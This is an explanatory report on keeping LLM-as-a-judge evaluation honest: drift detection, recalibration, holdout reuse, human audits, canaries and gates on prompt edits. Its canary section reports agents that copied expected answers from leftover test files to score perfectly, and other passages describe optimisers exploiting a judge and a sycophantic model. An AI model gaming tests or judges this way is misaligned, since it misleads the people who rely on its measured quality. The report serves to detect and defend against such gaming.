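4. The software makes a small imaginary bet that the gap has changed, and updates its stake.
5. If the stake grows large enough, the software raises an alarm about the judge.
6. A separate monitor watches the live scores, and a rule compares the two alarms.

The bets use the gap on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

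If q is the baseline on this scale and λ is the size of the bet, a bet that the judge has become harsher multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(q − g)

Suppose the human labels on the retailer's anchors average 0.85 and the judge's scores initially average 0.88, so q is 0.515. With λ at 2, an anchor with a g of 0.465 multiplies the stake by 1.10, and one with a g of 0.565 multiplies it by 0.90. The average factor is 1 while the judge stays the same. After the judge's average falls to 0.84, the average factor rises to 1.04, so the stake tends to grow.

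The software chooses each bet using only earlier results, and the stake can't go below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The retailer runs one game to detect a harsher judge and another to detect a more lenient one, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 percent.

This limit is anytime-valid, meaning it holds however often the team checks the results and whenever it decides to stop. An ordinary test with a 5 percent error rate keeps to that rate only if the team checks once, at a time fixed in advance. Li repeated such a test after every anchor score on simulated streams of assistant answers in which the judge never changed. It raised false alarms in 75 percent of the streams, compared with 3 percent for the betting method.

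The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed or late ones. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across anchors, the retailer would need roughly 160 anchor scores to detect its four-point fall, even with well-chosen bets. At one anchor for every five live answers, collecting those scores takes about 800 answers.

The last step attributes the alarm to a change in either the system or the judge. If only the live monitor raises an alarm, the step attributes it to the system. If the anchors raise one first, or within a set number of items after the live alarm, the step attributes it to the judge. This waiting period, called the guard window, is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores and may set off the live monitor first.

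Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items. After item 300, the judge changed either to a slightly more lenient model from the same provider or to the same model with a stricter prompt, which resembles a rubric edit.

| Change | Anchors | Result for assistant answers | Result for summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | 50, one scored every 20 items | Detected in 4 of 60 runs | Detected in 4 of 60 |
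| More lenient model | 200, one every 5 items | Detected in 60 of 60 | Detected in 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 50 items | 200, one every 5 items | Blamed on the judge in 91 of 120 | Blamed on the judge in 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 300 items | 200, one every 5 items | Blamed on the judge in 110 of 120 | Blamed on the judge in 120 of 120 |

In the runs with the stricter prompt, whenever the method didn't attribute the change to the judge, it attributed it to the system. Using too few anchors can make this error much more common. In a test with a large artificial shift on the assistant answers, with 50 anchors scored every 20 items, the method attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

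The lenient model never led to a false verdict against the system, but this was partly because the live monitor checked only for falling scores. Even with 200 anchors, the median detection came about 500 items after the change.

The method also assumes that the human labels still represent the standard the team wants. The test pools all topics, so it has less power to detect a judge that changed on only one topic, such as battery questions. When the judge and the system change together, the verdict is, by design, only that the judge changed. Li advises distrusting the live monitor after such a verdict until the team has set a new baseline.

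### When the shift is uneven

The retailer's calculation assumed that the judge changed by the same amount on the anchors and the live answers. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having old and new versions of several judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They compared the shift in scores on 48 anchors, half of them chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed, with the shift on a larger pool of other proposals. The table gives average shifts in standard deviations.

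| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | Not reported |

The second Gemma figure is too small to distinguish from zero. If the retailer's judge behaved like the GPT pair, a four-point fall on the anchors would mean a fall of about 6.5 points on live answers, and the answers would actually have improved by 1.5 points. If it behaved like the Gemma pair, the judge would account for only 1.5 points, and the answers would have got worse by 3.5. (These conversions are rough, because Zhang and Yang scaled each shift by the spread of its own set of scores.)

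They describe a judge with a simple model:

score = g(w·z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, w gives their weights, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that converts the total into a score. A new version can change each part:

- A change in b moves every score in the same direction and keeps their order, so the team can convert old scores into new ones.
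- A change in w makes some answers swap places. No conversion can restore the order, so the team has to rescore the old answers or keep the old judge.
- If g becomes nearly flat, almost everything gets the same score and the team shouldn't use the new judge.

Qwen was mostly an example of the first type and Gemma of the second. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Mistral was an example of the third type. Its new version gave 93 percent of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each, so a team that read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem.

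In a closed loop, the ranking of the scores matters most. The same version of a judge gives somewhat different scores each time, so the top 30 percent changes even without a new version. Switching to a new version increased that change by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on anchor items before using it. The team first checks whether more than half the scores are identical or the judge barely separates good items from bad. It then checks whether the ranking of the items changed more than it does when the same version of the judge scores them twice, and finally whether more than 10 percent of items crossed the pass mark. Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, and have since tried them on only two other pairs of models.

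### New kinds of answers

Even a careful check on fixed anchors can't reveal failures that occur only on answers unlike the anchors. The new Mistral judge gave nearly every research proposal the same score but still distinguished good code reviews from bad ones in a separate test, so anchors made of code reviews would not have revealed the problem.

The retailer could have this problem even if the judge didn't change. Suppose it labels its anchors in January, and in June an optimiser finds that opening answers with "According to our returns policy" makes the judge score them too highly. None of the anchors contains the phrase, so their average stays at 0.88 while the live score rises and people find more errors. The same could happen if the retailer launched a trade-in scheme that none of the anchors mentions.

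To catch such failures, the retailer also has to label recent answers. It can add a new batch every month but should report each batch separately. The old anchors show whether the judge has changed, and the new ones show whether it still agrees with people. Mixing the batches would make the average move whenever one was harder than the last.

### When people change their standard

Human labels can also go out of date, because people revise their standards as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners use a tool that drafts tests for a language model's output and selects those that best match the user's grades. Most graded the output of a prompt that extracted names from tweets.

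Five participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns. Another participant, who had to rethink whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

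Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, since people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead gave bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier decisions. The study shows that people's standards change as they grade, but the sessions lasted about an hour, so it doesn't show how much those standards would change over months.

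The retailer's reviewers might at first pass any answer whose claims are all supported. After reading complaints about opened headphones, they might decide that an answer about returns must also mention the exclusions. If the team adds this rule to the rubric, the judge will fail anchors about returns that omit the exclusions but are still labelled "good". Li's method would then correctly report that the judge had changed, but the error would be in the outdated labels.

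The team should therefore start a new series of scores when it edits the rubric. It can relabel the anchors under the new standard, then score one week's answers with both rubrics to measure how much of the change on the dashboard comes from the edit.

### Recalibration as a second loop

When a judge no longer agrees with people, the team can recalibrate it, most simply by converting its scores to the old scale. For the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang found that a conversion based on the anchors cut the share of proposals on the wrong side of the pass mark from 33 to 19 percent. But for Qwen and Gemma, even a straight-line conversion fitted to all the proposals in the pool explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how individual scores had changed.

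The other way is to rewrite the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with human labels. The team is then optimising the prompt for agreement with those labels, which creates a second loop that can overfit like the first.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of this work on the judge that rated software projects from 1 to 5. The test set had 54 projects.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Average error |
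|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to check the code step by step | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for another type of leak | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Same rubric, but the judge writes its rationale before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

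The four rewrites of the rubric brought no lasting gain. The improvement in round 6 has a plausible explanation, since a language model that gives the score first can only use its rationale to justify that score. But the evidence is thin, because the gain is five projects over round 5 and only three over the starting rubric.

A judge that agreed with 80 percent of its 15 tuning cases agreed with 51.9 percent of the full 54. (Wahi elsewhere gives the number of tuning cases as 10.) Choosing the best-scoring rubric from several could alone produce most of this difference. If a team tried 20 rubrics that each had a true agreement rate of 52 percent, and their errors were independent, the best would agree with about 75 percent of 15 cases by luck. Wahi doesn't say how many versions the team tried.

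The labels may explain part of the difference too. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 projects. The other 39 reference labels came from a model that the team had adjusted until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, so the judge was mostly being compared with another model. Wahi acknowledges this and says the alternative was having no benchmark.

Rewriting a judge's prompt can work better with more labels. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* covers a judge that checks whether passages support a statement, the task behind a faithfulness score. Snowflake's engineers used TextGrad to tune the prompt on one dataset where the judge was too lenient, then tested the new prompt on 11,000 held-out examples from 11 datasets.

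| Judge's prompt | Statements passed that had support | Supported statements passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 88% |
| Tuned | 78% | 85% |

The number of unsupported statements that passed fell from 2,504 to 1,088. The optimiser had added only two short instructions, one warning against high scores without clear evidence. The prompt didn't improve when the engineers tuned it on a random mix of all the datasets instead. These results come from Snowflake's own blog, but the large holdout makes them stronger evidence than a gain of a few projects.

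The type of human feedback also matters. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, tuned three judges at Netflix that check short messages telling members why the service recommended a title. The team had about 900 labeled messages, with a rater's written reason for every failure. For one of the three criteria, tuning on the pass/fail labels alone made the judge worse at catching bad messages in every iteration. The judge improved when the tuning process also compared its reasons with the raters'.

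### Recalibrating as the traffic changes

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied what happens when a team keeps recalibrating an unchanged judge model while the conversations it scores change. In their system, a controller decides when to recalibrate, a dispatcher chooses an optimiser, a sample selector picks the labeled examples, and the optimiser rewrites the judge's prompt.

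They tested it on e-commerce chats that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each stream had 500 turns, and after turn 214 they abruptly changed the mix of good and bad turns. The system recalibrated on a schedule, with the last round before the change at turn 163 and the next at turn 265. For one of the three types of stream, the table shows how much smaller the judge's average error was than with its original prompt.

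| Judge model | What the optimiser changed | Before the change | Just after | Final turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Rubric | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Whole prompt with GEPA, then worked examples | 51% | 21% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 | Rubric | 59% | −11% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 | Worked examples | 40% | 40% | 32% |

The two judges with tuned rubrics had the largest gains before the change, but just after it they did worse than they would have with untuned rubrics. More recalibration helped them recover, though not to their earlier level. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubrics may have become too specialised for the earlier conversations, but their experiments don't prove it. Each figure is the median of only three runs.

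When the controller recalibrated sooner, in response to errors in the latest 20 turns instead of on the schedule, the average error over the whole stream fell from 0.53 to 0.47 for one rubric method and from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA. But the controller had an immediate human rating for every turn, and a retailer with that much human feedback would have little need for a judge.

### A weekly check with fresh answers

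Netflix used a less demanding arrangement during a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members. Kong and colleagues report that people rated a new sample of about 300 messages each week. The sample included messages that the judge had passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people labeled each message, and the majority label was treated as correct.

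The team then scored the judge and each rater against the majority. It raised an alert if the judge fell below this limit on any measure:

raters' average − 2 × standard deviation between raters

For example, if three raters catch 92, 88 and 84 percent of the bad messages, their average is 88 and the standard deviation is 4, so the judge must catch at least 80 percent. In a harder week, the raters might catch 90, 80 and 70 percent, which lowers the limit to 60 percent. The judge therefore doesn't fail for missing messages that people also find difficult. But unclear guidelines also make raters disagree, which lowers the limit just when the team needs to look more closely. A standard deviation from three raters is also very imprecise.

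The judge stayed above the limit every week, including on new titles. The alert never triggered, so the experiment didn't test whether recalibrating after an alert would work on live traffic.

The raters still found problems that the agreement figures did not reflect. Some messages compared two stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every criterion but read strangely. When such a problem recurred, Netflix's writing experts revised the guidelines that both the raters and the judge follow.

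One revision therefore changes both sides of the comparison. If the retailer did the same, its judge and reviewers could agree 90 percent of the time both before and after an edit, even if both failed twice as many answers afterward. To measure the edit's effect, the retailer would need its reviewers to grade the same week's sample under both versions of the guidelines.

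## Independent checks: held-out tests, human audits and planted cases

Rescoring old anchors shows whether the judge has changed, but an unchanged judge can still overrate the answers a new prompt produces. To find out whether a change helped, the retailer needs evidence that wasn't used to choose it. Held-out tests, human audits and planted cases can supply this evidence, but each loses its value in a different way.

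| Check | Failure it catches | Main cost | How it wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Changes that only suit the tuning questions | Questions the optimiser can't use | Each look reveals something about the questions |
| Human audit | Answers that the judge overrates | Reviewers' time | The labels describe an older version of the assistant |
| Second judge | Errors peculiar to the first judge | More model calls | The team starts selecting on its scores too |
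| Paired metrics | Gains in one quality at the expense of another | Answer keys for the second metric | The optimiser finds a loss that neither metric measures |
| Canary cases | Leaked answers | A few specially written cases | The case becomes known |
| Blind evaluation | Changes tailored to the evaluator | A separate evaluation team | Reported scores reveal what the evaluator rewards |
| Randomised test | High scores that don't help customers | Traffic and time | The outcome becomes the next target |

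### Why a holdout wears out

A holdout is a set of test cases that the team keeps from the optimiser and uses only to check a finished change. The first score is trustworthy because the prompt can't have been tuned to these cases. If the team revises the prompt in response to that score and tests again on the same cases, the second score is less trustworthy.

Suppose the retailer has 200 holdout questions and the assistant answers 160 of them correctly. The team tries 20 small edits in a row, none of which changes true quality. Each edit changes the result on four questions, and each changed result is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The team keeps an edit whenever the score rises.

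An edit adds four correct answers with probability 1/16 and two with probability 4/16. Otherwise the team discards it, so the average gain per attempted edit is 4/16 + 8/16 = 0.75 answers. After 20 attempted edits, the assistant gets about 175 answers right. Its score has risen from 80 to 87.5 percent, but its true quality is still 80 percent.

If the team had instead tested all 20 edits separately against the original prompt and kept the best, the score could have risen by at most four answers, or 2 points. It can rise further when each edit builds on the last one kept, because the chance gains add up.

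Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this adaptive reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They explain that it is easy to allow for a list of tests fixed in advance, but not for tests that depend on earlier results. They cite a 1983 simulation by Freedman, who selected the variables that looked significant in random data and then ran a regression on the same data. The regression showed relationships that didn't exist.

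### Limiting what each look reveals

The damage depends on how much the optimiser learns from each look. If a team fixes k prompts in advance and scores them on n questions, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

An adaptive optimiser has no fixed list of prompts to choose from, but Dwork and colleagues show how to count the prompts it could reach. Ten rounds of pass/fail feedback can lead it to at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prompts. An exact score on 200 questions has 201 possible values, so ten exact scores can lead it to at most about 10²³ prompts. Putting either count into the formula gives the largest error to expect in the final prompt's score, with 95 percent confidence.

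| Feedback in each of ten rounds | Possible final prompts | Largest likely error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.10 |
| Pass or fail | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| Exact score | About 10²³ | 0.38 |

These are worst cases, and most optimisers will do far less damage. But they show why the retailer should take only a yes-or-no result from the holdout instead of a score with three decimal places.

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares the score on the training questions with the score on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that; otherwise, the method returns the holdout score with random noise added. The analyst can then make a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of holdout cases, n, as long as they overfit no more than about n² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitting as the method's main weakness, and an optimiser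 that follows a flawed score could reach the limit sooner than a careful analyst.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 2.5 points, none of the retailer's 20 useless edits could have registered, because none could gain more than 2 points, but a real improvement of 2 points would not have registered either.

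When a contestant goes from 20 entries to 2,000, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while the Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows by only about a third. But that limit is too loose to use on a small test. With 20 entries and 200 questions, the formula gives an error of about 0.25, even before multiplying by its unknown constant.

Reusing a holdout doesn't always cause much overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little in the real entries from a contest on the competition site Kaggle, and their Ladder algorithm produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. But when they deliberately attacked an ordinary leaderboard, its accuracy fell quickly.

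According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases the Ladder needs also grows in proportion to the number of accounts using it. If the retailer runs separate optimisers for prompts, retrieval and documents on one holdout, each counts as an account, so the holdout needs roughly three times as many questions for the same guarantee.

The retailer can also refresh the holdout each month by moving the most-used questions to the training set and replacing them with recent ones that a person has answered. Near-duplicates should stay in the same set, because tuning a prompt on "Can I return opened earbuds?" effectively tunes it on "Do you take back earbuds I've opened?" too.

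### What a small holdout can show

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a careful way to hold out test cases. The software scores every case once, splits the suite into two parts with the same share of passes, and freezes the split. After each round, it reads only the overall pass rate on the held-out part, so the optimiser never sees which of those cases failed.

On the largest suite, with 81 training cases and 19 held out, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points in training and 10.5 points on the holdout. The holdout result is consistent with a real improvement but is weak evidence for one, because it is a net gain of only two cases. If only two results changed, and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, both would improve one time in four. The holdout pass rate can only move in steps of 5.3 points, so 10.5 is the closest it could come to 11.1, which weakens Wahi's argument that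 such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Most of Wahi's other holdouts had four to eight cases, so each case changed the score by 12 to 25 points. The system warns of overfitting when the training score rises and the holdout score doesn't. If an edit fixes 10 percent of all cases and breaks none, a small holdout will often contain none of the fixed cases, so its score won't rise and the system will give a false warning.

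| Cases in the holdout | Chance of a false warning |
|---|---|
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 19 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Wahi calls the small holdouts a smoke alarm rather than a measurement, and skips the holdout entirely for suites of fewer than 20 cases.

A holdout scored by the same judge can't reveal that a prompt exploits that judge, even if the holdout is large and fresh. To detect this, the retailer needs correct answers on file or human readers.

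### Correcting the judge with a human audit

In an audit, people read a random sample of claims and decide whether the passages support each one. Comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of supported claims that it passes, and its specificity, the share of unsupported claims that it fails.

The observed score is the share of all claims that the judge passes. It includes supported claims that the judge rightly passes and unsupported ones that it wrongly passes:

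observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share of supported claims gives the correction:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and add a confidence interval that accounts for random variation in both the judge's sample and the human labels.

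Suppose the retailer's audit finds a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and the judge passes 88.5 percent of claims. The corrected pass rate is (0.885 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.585 / 0.65 = 0.90.

Now an optimiser finds that answers beginning "According to our returns policy" score well. The judge passes almost any answer that begins this way, although neither the judge nor its rubric has changed.

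| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True faithfulness | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Observed score | 0.885 | 0.938 |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Corrected with the new error rates | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The assistant has become 5 points worse, but its observed score has risen by 5 points. Correcting the score with the old error rates makes the mistake larger, because it divides the rise by 0.65 and so reports a rise of 8 points. The old anchors don't contain the phrase, so the retailer has to label fresh answers after each change.

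According to Lee and colleagues, the correction stays valid when the share of good answers changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. That assumption fails here because an optimiser that learns to raise the judge's scores changes those error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label fresh answers anyway, the team could simply report the share they found supported. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that share and uses the judge to make it more precise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a later version, PPI++:

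estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all claims − judge's average on the labeled claims)

If the judge passes a larger share of all claims than of the labeled ones, the labeled sample was probably a little harder than usual, so the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts match the human labels. If they are unrelated, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is essentially the human average.

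Suppose the retailer's reviewers label 200 claims from the new version and find 84 percent supported. The judge passes 93 percent of the same claims and 93.8 percent of all claims. With λ at 0.6, the estimate is 0.84 + 0.6 × (0.938 − 0.93) = 0.845, close to the true rate of 0.85. Labels from the old version would have given an estimate of about 0.93.

The table compares the methods' 95 percent margins of error for the retailer, calculated for 200 randomly chosen human labels and a very large number of judged claims.

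| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.9 points |
| Correction with fresh error rates | ±5.4 points | ±10.9 points |
| PPI++ with fresh labels | ±3.3 points | ±4.5 points |

Lee and colleagues prove that the correction is more precise than using human labels alone only when the judge is accurate enough. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims must be right about 93 percent of the time when true faithfulness is 0.90. They estimated the accuracy of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

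They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the confidence interval to less than 0.1. But the corrected accuracy there is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction. On the Chatbot Arena data, their intervals were between 0.18 and 0.27 wide on average.

A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is hard to detect with samples this small. To detect it four times in five, the retailer would need about 680 labeled claims from each version, or about 510 with PPI++. Labeling 510 claims at two minutes each takes 17 hours. Each claim should come from a different answer, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

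Fiedler tested these methods by comparing two language models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was slightly more accurate, but the judge was much worse at grading it. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect grading) was 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second.

| Method | First model's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +0.048 | |
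| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. PPI++ ranked the right model higher but overestimated its lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. This judge was unusually poor. It did better on mathematics questions, and its error rates for the two models did not differ significantly there, but the correction with shared rates still gave a difference of −0.089 when the true difference was +0.003.

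Fiedler recommends that every report of judge-based results state whether the scores are corrected, where the human labels came from and how many there were, and the judge's error rates for each system compared, with confidence intervals.

### Second judges

A judge model from another family is cheaper than a human reviewer and doesn't share all of the first judge's biases. If the first judge's score rises after a release and the second's doesn't, the team has a reason to investigate.

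Do Rosario and colleagues used three judges from different model families to grade commercial products, but each judge shared a family with one of the products, and two ran on the same model as a product they were grading. The whole study cost less than $900 for about 33,000 judge votes and 16,000 calls to the products.

The judges rarely disagreed. Usage limits temporarily left 815 of the 11,080 gradings with only two votes, and those votes were tied in 12 cases. The tie-break rule let one designated judge decide these cases. The missing votes later reversed all 12 decisions, 10 of them in favour of the researchers' own product. Using only two judges and the tie-break rule would therefore have put that product at a small disadvantage.

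Agreement among judges does not prove that they are right. Suppose each of three judges passes 20 percent of unsupported claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will pass only 0.8 percent of those claims. If half of each judge's mistakes come from claims that fool every judge, all three will pass about 10 percent. Models trained on similar text can easily share such mistakes.

The retailer can have people read the answers its judges disagree on. It should also have them read some that both judges passed, or it will miss the errors the judges share. Once the team uses the second judge to choose between prompts, the optimiser can exploit that judge too.

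### Paired metrics

A shortcut that raises one score often lowers another, so the retailer can pair each score it optimises with one that the likely shortcut would worsen.

| Optimised score | Paired metric | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Share of the expected facts in the answer | Short or empty answers |
| Number of risk flags | Refusals on questions the help pages answer | Declining too often |
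| Context relevance | Share of the needed pages fetched | Fetching too few pages |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Customers who ask again within a week | Flattery and early goodbyes |

Dietz and colleagues describe a filter in Crucible that deleted sentences covering none of the facts the system was looking for. This raised the number of facts per sentence by 11 to 140 percent, depending on the settings. The researchers expected coverage of the answer key to fall, because deleting sentences can't add facts, but some short reports gained coverage.

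The team should read the two metrics separately. In the training experiment on copying, the version with a KL penalty scored higher for faithfulness but included fewer of the expected facts. An average of the two would have risen slightly and hidden the loss of facts.

A pair of metrics also stops working when the system can exploit both at once, as Crucible did when it had the answer key and the judge's prompts.

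### Canary cases

A canary case is a planted test case that no system can pass legitimately, so a pass reveals a leak or a fault. Wahi discovered the idea by accident. One of the 47 contract cases in a test suite was badly written. Its answer key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no sensible reading of the contract would support.

Several runs scored 47 out of 47 even though one case was impossible to pass, which made it obvious that answers had leaked. The agents had copied the expected answers from files left over from earlier tests. The leak affected nearly every case. Without access to those files, the same agent passed 68.1 percent of the cases. Across six suites, runs with the leak all scored 100 percent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent.

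Wahi now plants such cases, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. The retailer could write a test question about a return and put an invented reference code in the answer key. The code isn't on any help page, so an assistant that produces it must have had access to the key. Software should check for the exact code, because a lenient LLM judge might mark "I don't know" as correct and cause a false alarm.

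The canary should be in the holdout, because an optimiser that saw it among the failures would try to fix it, perhaps by adding the code to the prompt. Canaries can also miss selective cheating, since an agent that copied only some of the answers could fail the canary and still have an inflated score, though Wahi hasn't observed this.

In do Rosario and colleagues' paper, the word refers instead to questions that the documents don't answer. A system can pass these by declining to answer. Gemini's product answered almost every time, and 33 of its 53 answers were factually correct, so an ordinary accuracy test would have marked those 33 as passes. The retailer can get a clearer signal by asking about a product it has invented, since no model can have learned its return policy elsewhere. The question stops working if somebody publishes a page about the product, or if a loop that stores answers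 adds an answer about it to the index.

### Blind evaluation

Blinding graders to which version wrote an answer keeps them from favouring the one they expect to win. Do Rosario and colleagues hid the products behind anonymous labels, shuffled the questions, and matched labels to products only after grading. They also froze the settings before the main run and ruled out repeating a run because of its result.

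Developers who can't see the evaluator can't build it into the system or tailor a prompt to it. Dietz and colleagues recommend evaluation platforms that keep the test data hidden, such as the TREC Auto-Judge track. A company can do something similar on a small scale by having someone outside the assistant's team keep the questions, the answer key and the judge's prompt. The team submits a version and gets back a result.

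This slows debugging, because the developers can't read the failures. The secrecy also weakens over time because, as with any holdout, every result reveals a little about what the evaluator scores highly.

### Randomised tests with customers

All of these checks measure answers. To measure what happens to customers, the retailer can run a randomised test, in which it assigns half of them at random to the old version and half to the new one, then compares the groups. A product recall or a sale affects both groups equally, so it can't be mistaken for an effect of the change.

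The retailer should measure the outcome without using the judge, for example by checking whether a customer had to contact the company again or mailed back headphones that the warehouse refused. It should assign each customer, rather than each question, to one version so that nobody gets conflicting answers. To test an edit to the knowledge base, it needs a separate copy of the index for each group. Otherwise, both groups will receive the edited page.

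The main drawback is the number of customers each test needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in repeat contacts from 10 to 9 percent, the retailer needs about 13,500 customers in each group. For a rise in refused returns from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, it needs about 39,000. A small retailer could therefore test only a few large changes a year, and half the customers in each test would get the worse version.

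Even in a well-run test, an outcome that is quick or convenient to measure can mislead, as user ratings did in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o and "Love" reactions did in Meta's experiment. If the retailer chose the prompts with the fewest repeat contacts, an assistant that discouraged customers from writing again would look like an improvement.

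## Rules for accepting, releasing and undoing a change

The retailer's checks will sometimes disagree. A new prompt might raise the faithfulness score while human reviewers prefer the old answers. If the team can choose afterwards which result to believe, it will tend to choose the favourable one. It is safer to agree beforehand that a change must pass every check.

### Dividing the work

PROCTOR, the prompt-tuning system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, works roughly this way. It splits the work among four agents.

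| Agent | Can | Can't |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Diagnose why answers failed | Suggest wording for the prompt |
| Optimiser | Write an edit | Test or apply the edit |
| Reviewer | Approve or reject an edit | Write or apply one |
| Coordinator | Run tests, apply edits and undo them | Apply an edit that failed an earlier check |

The critic isn't allowed to suggest wording, because a model that both diagnosed the problem and wrote the edit might produce a diagnosis that fits the edit it was going to make anyway.

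Each edit then has to pass three gates:

1. Software checks the text. It rejects an edit that adds more than one worked example, changes more than two instructions (five in a planned restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or alters the required output format.
2. The reviewer, a language model, reads the edit. It assesses whether the new rule would hold for unseen cases and looks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case.
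3. The coordinator applies the edit and runs the training cases again. If the pass rate falls, it restores the old prompt.

After a rejection, the optimiser gets the reason and can revise the edit up to three times. The reviewer can't overturn a mechanical rejection. Running the gates in this order also saves money, since each one costs far more to run than the one before it.

### Thirteen rejections

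Wahi reports 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds of optimisation across the ten test suites.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed the impossible test case | 1 |

The six reversals are the best evidence for re-running the tests. The reviewer had approved all six edits, but one cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. That was probably the nine-case suite, falling from eight passes to three. Wahi doesn't give the size of the other falls, and chance may explain some of them, since re-running an unchanged suite could move the result by one case.

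The other rows are harder to interpret. Both rejections for too many examples occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples but the software allowed only one. The last two incidents happened in early runs, apparently before the gates had their present form.

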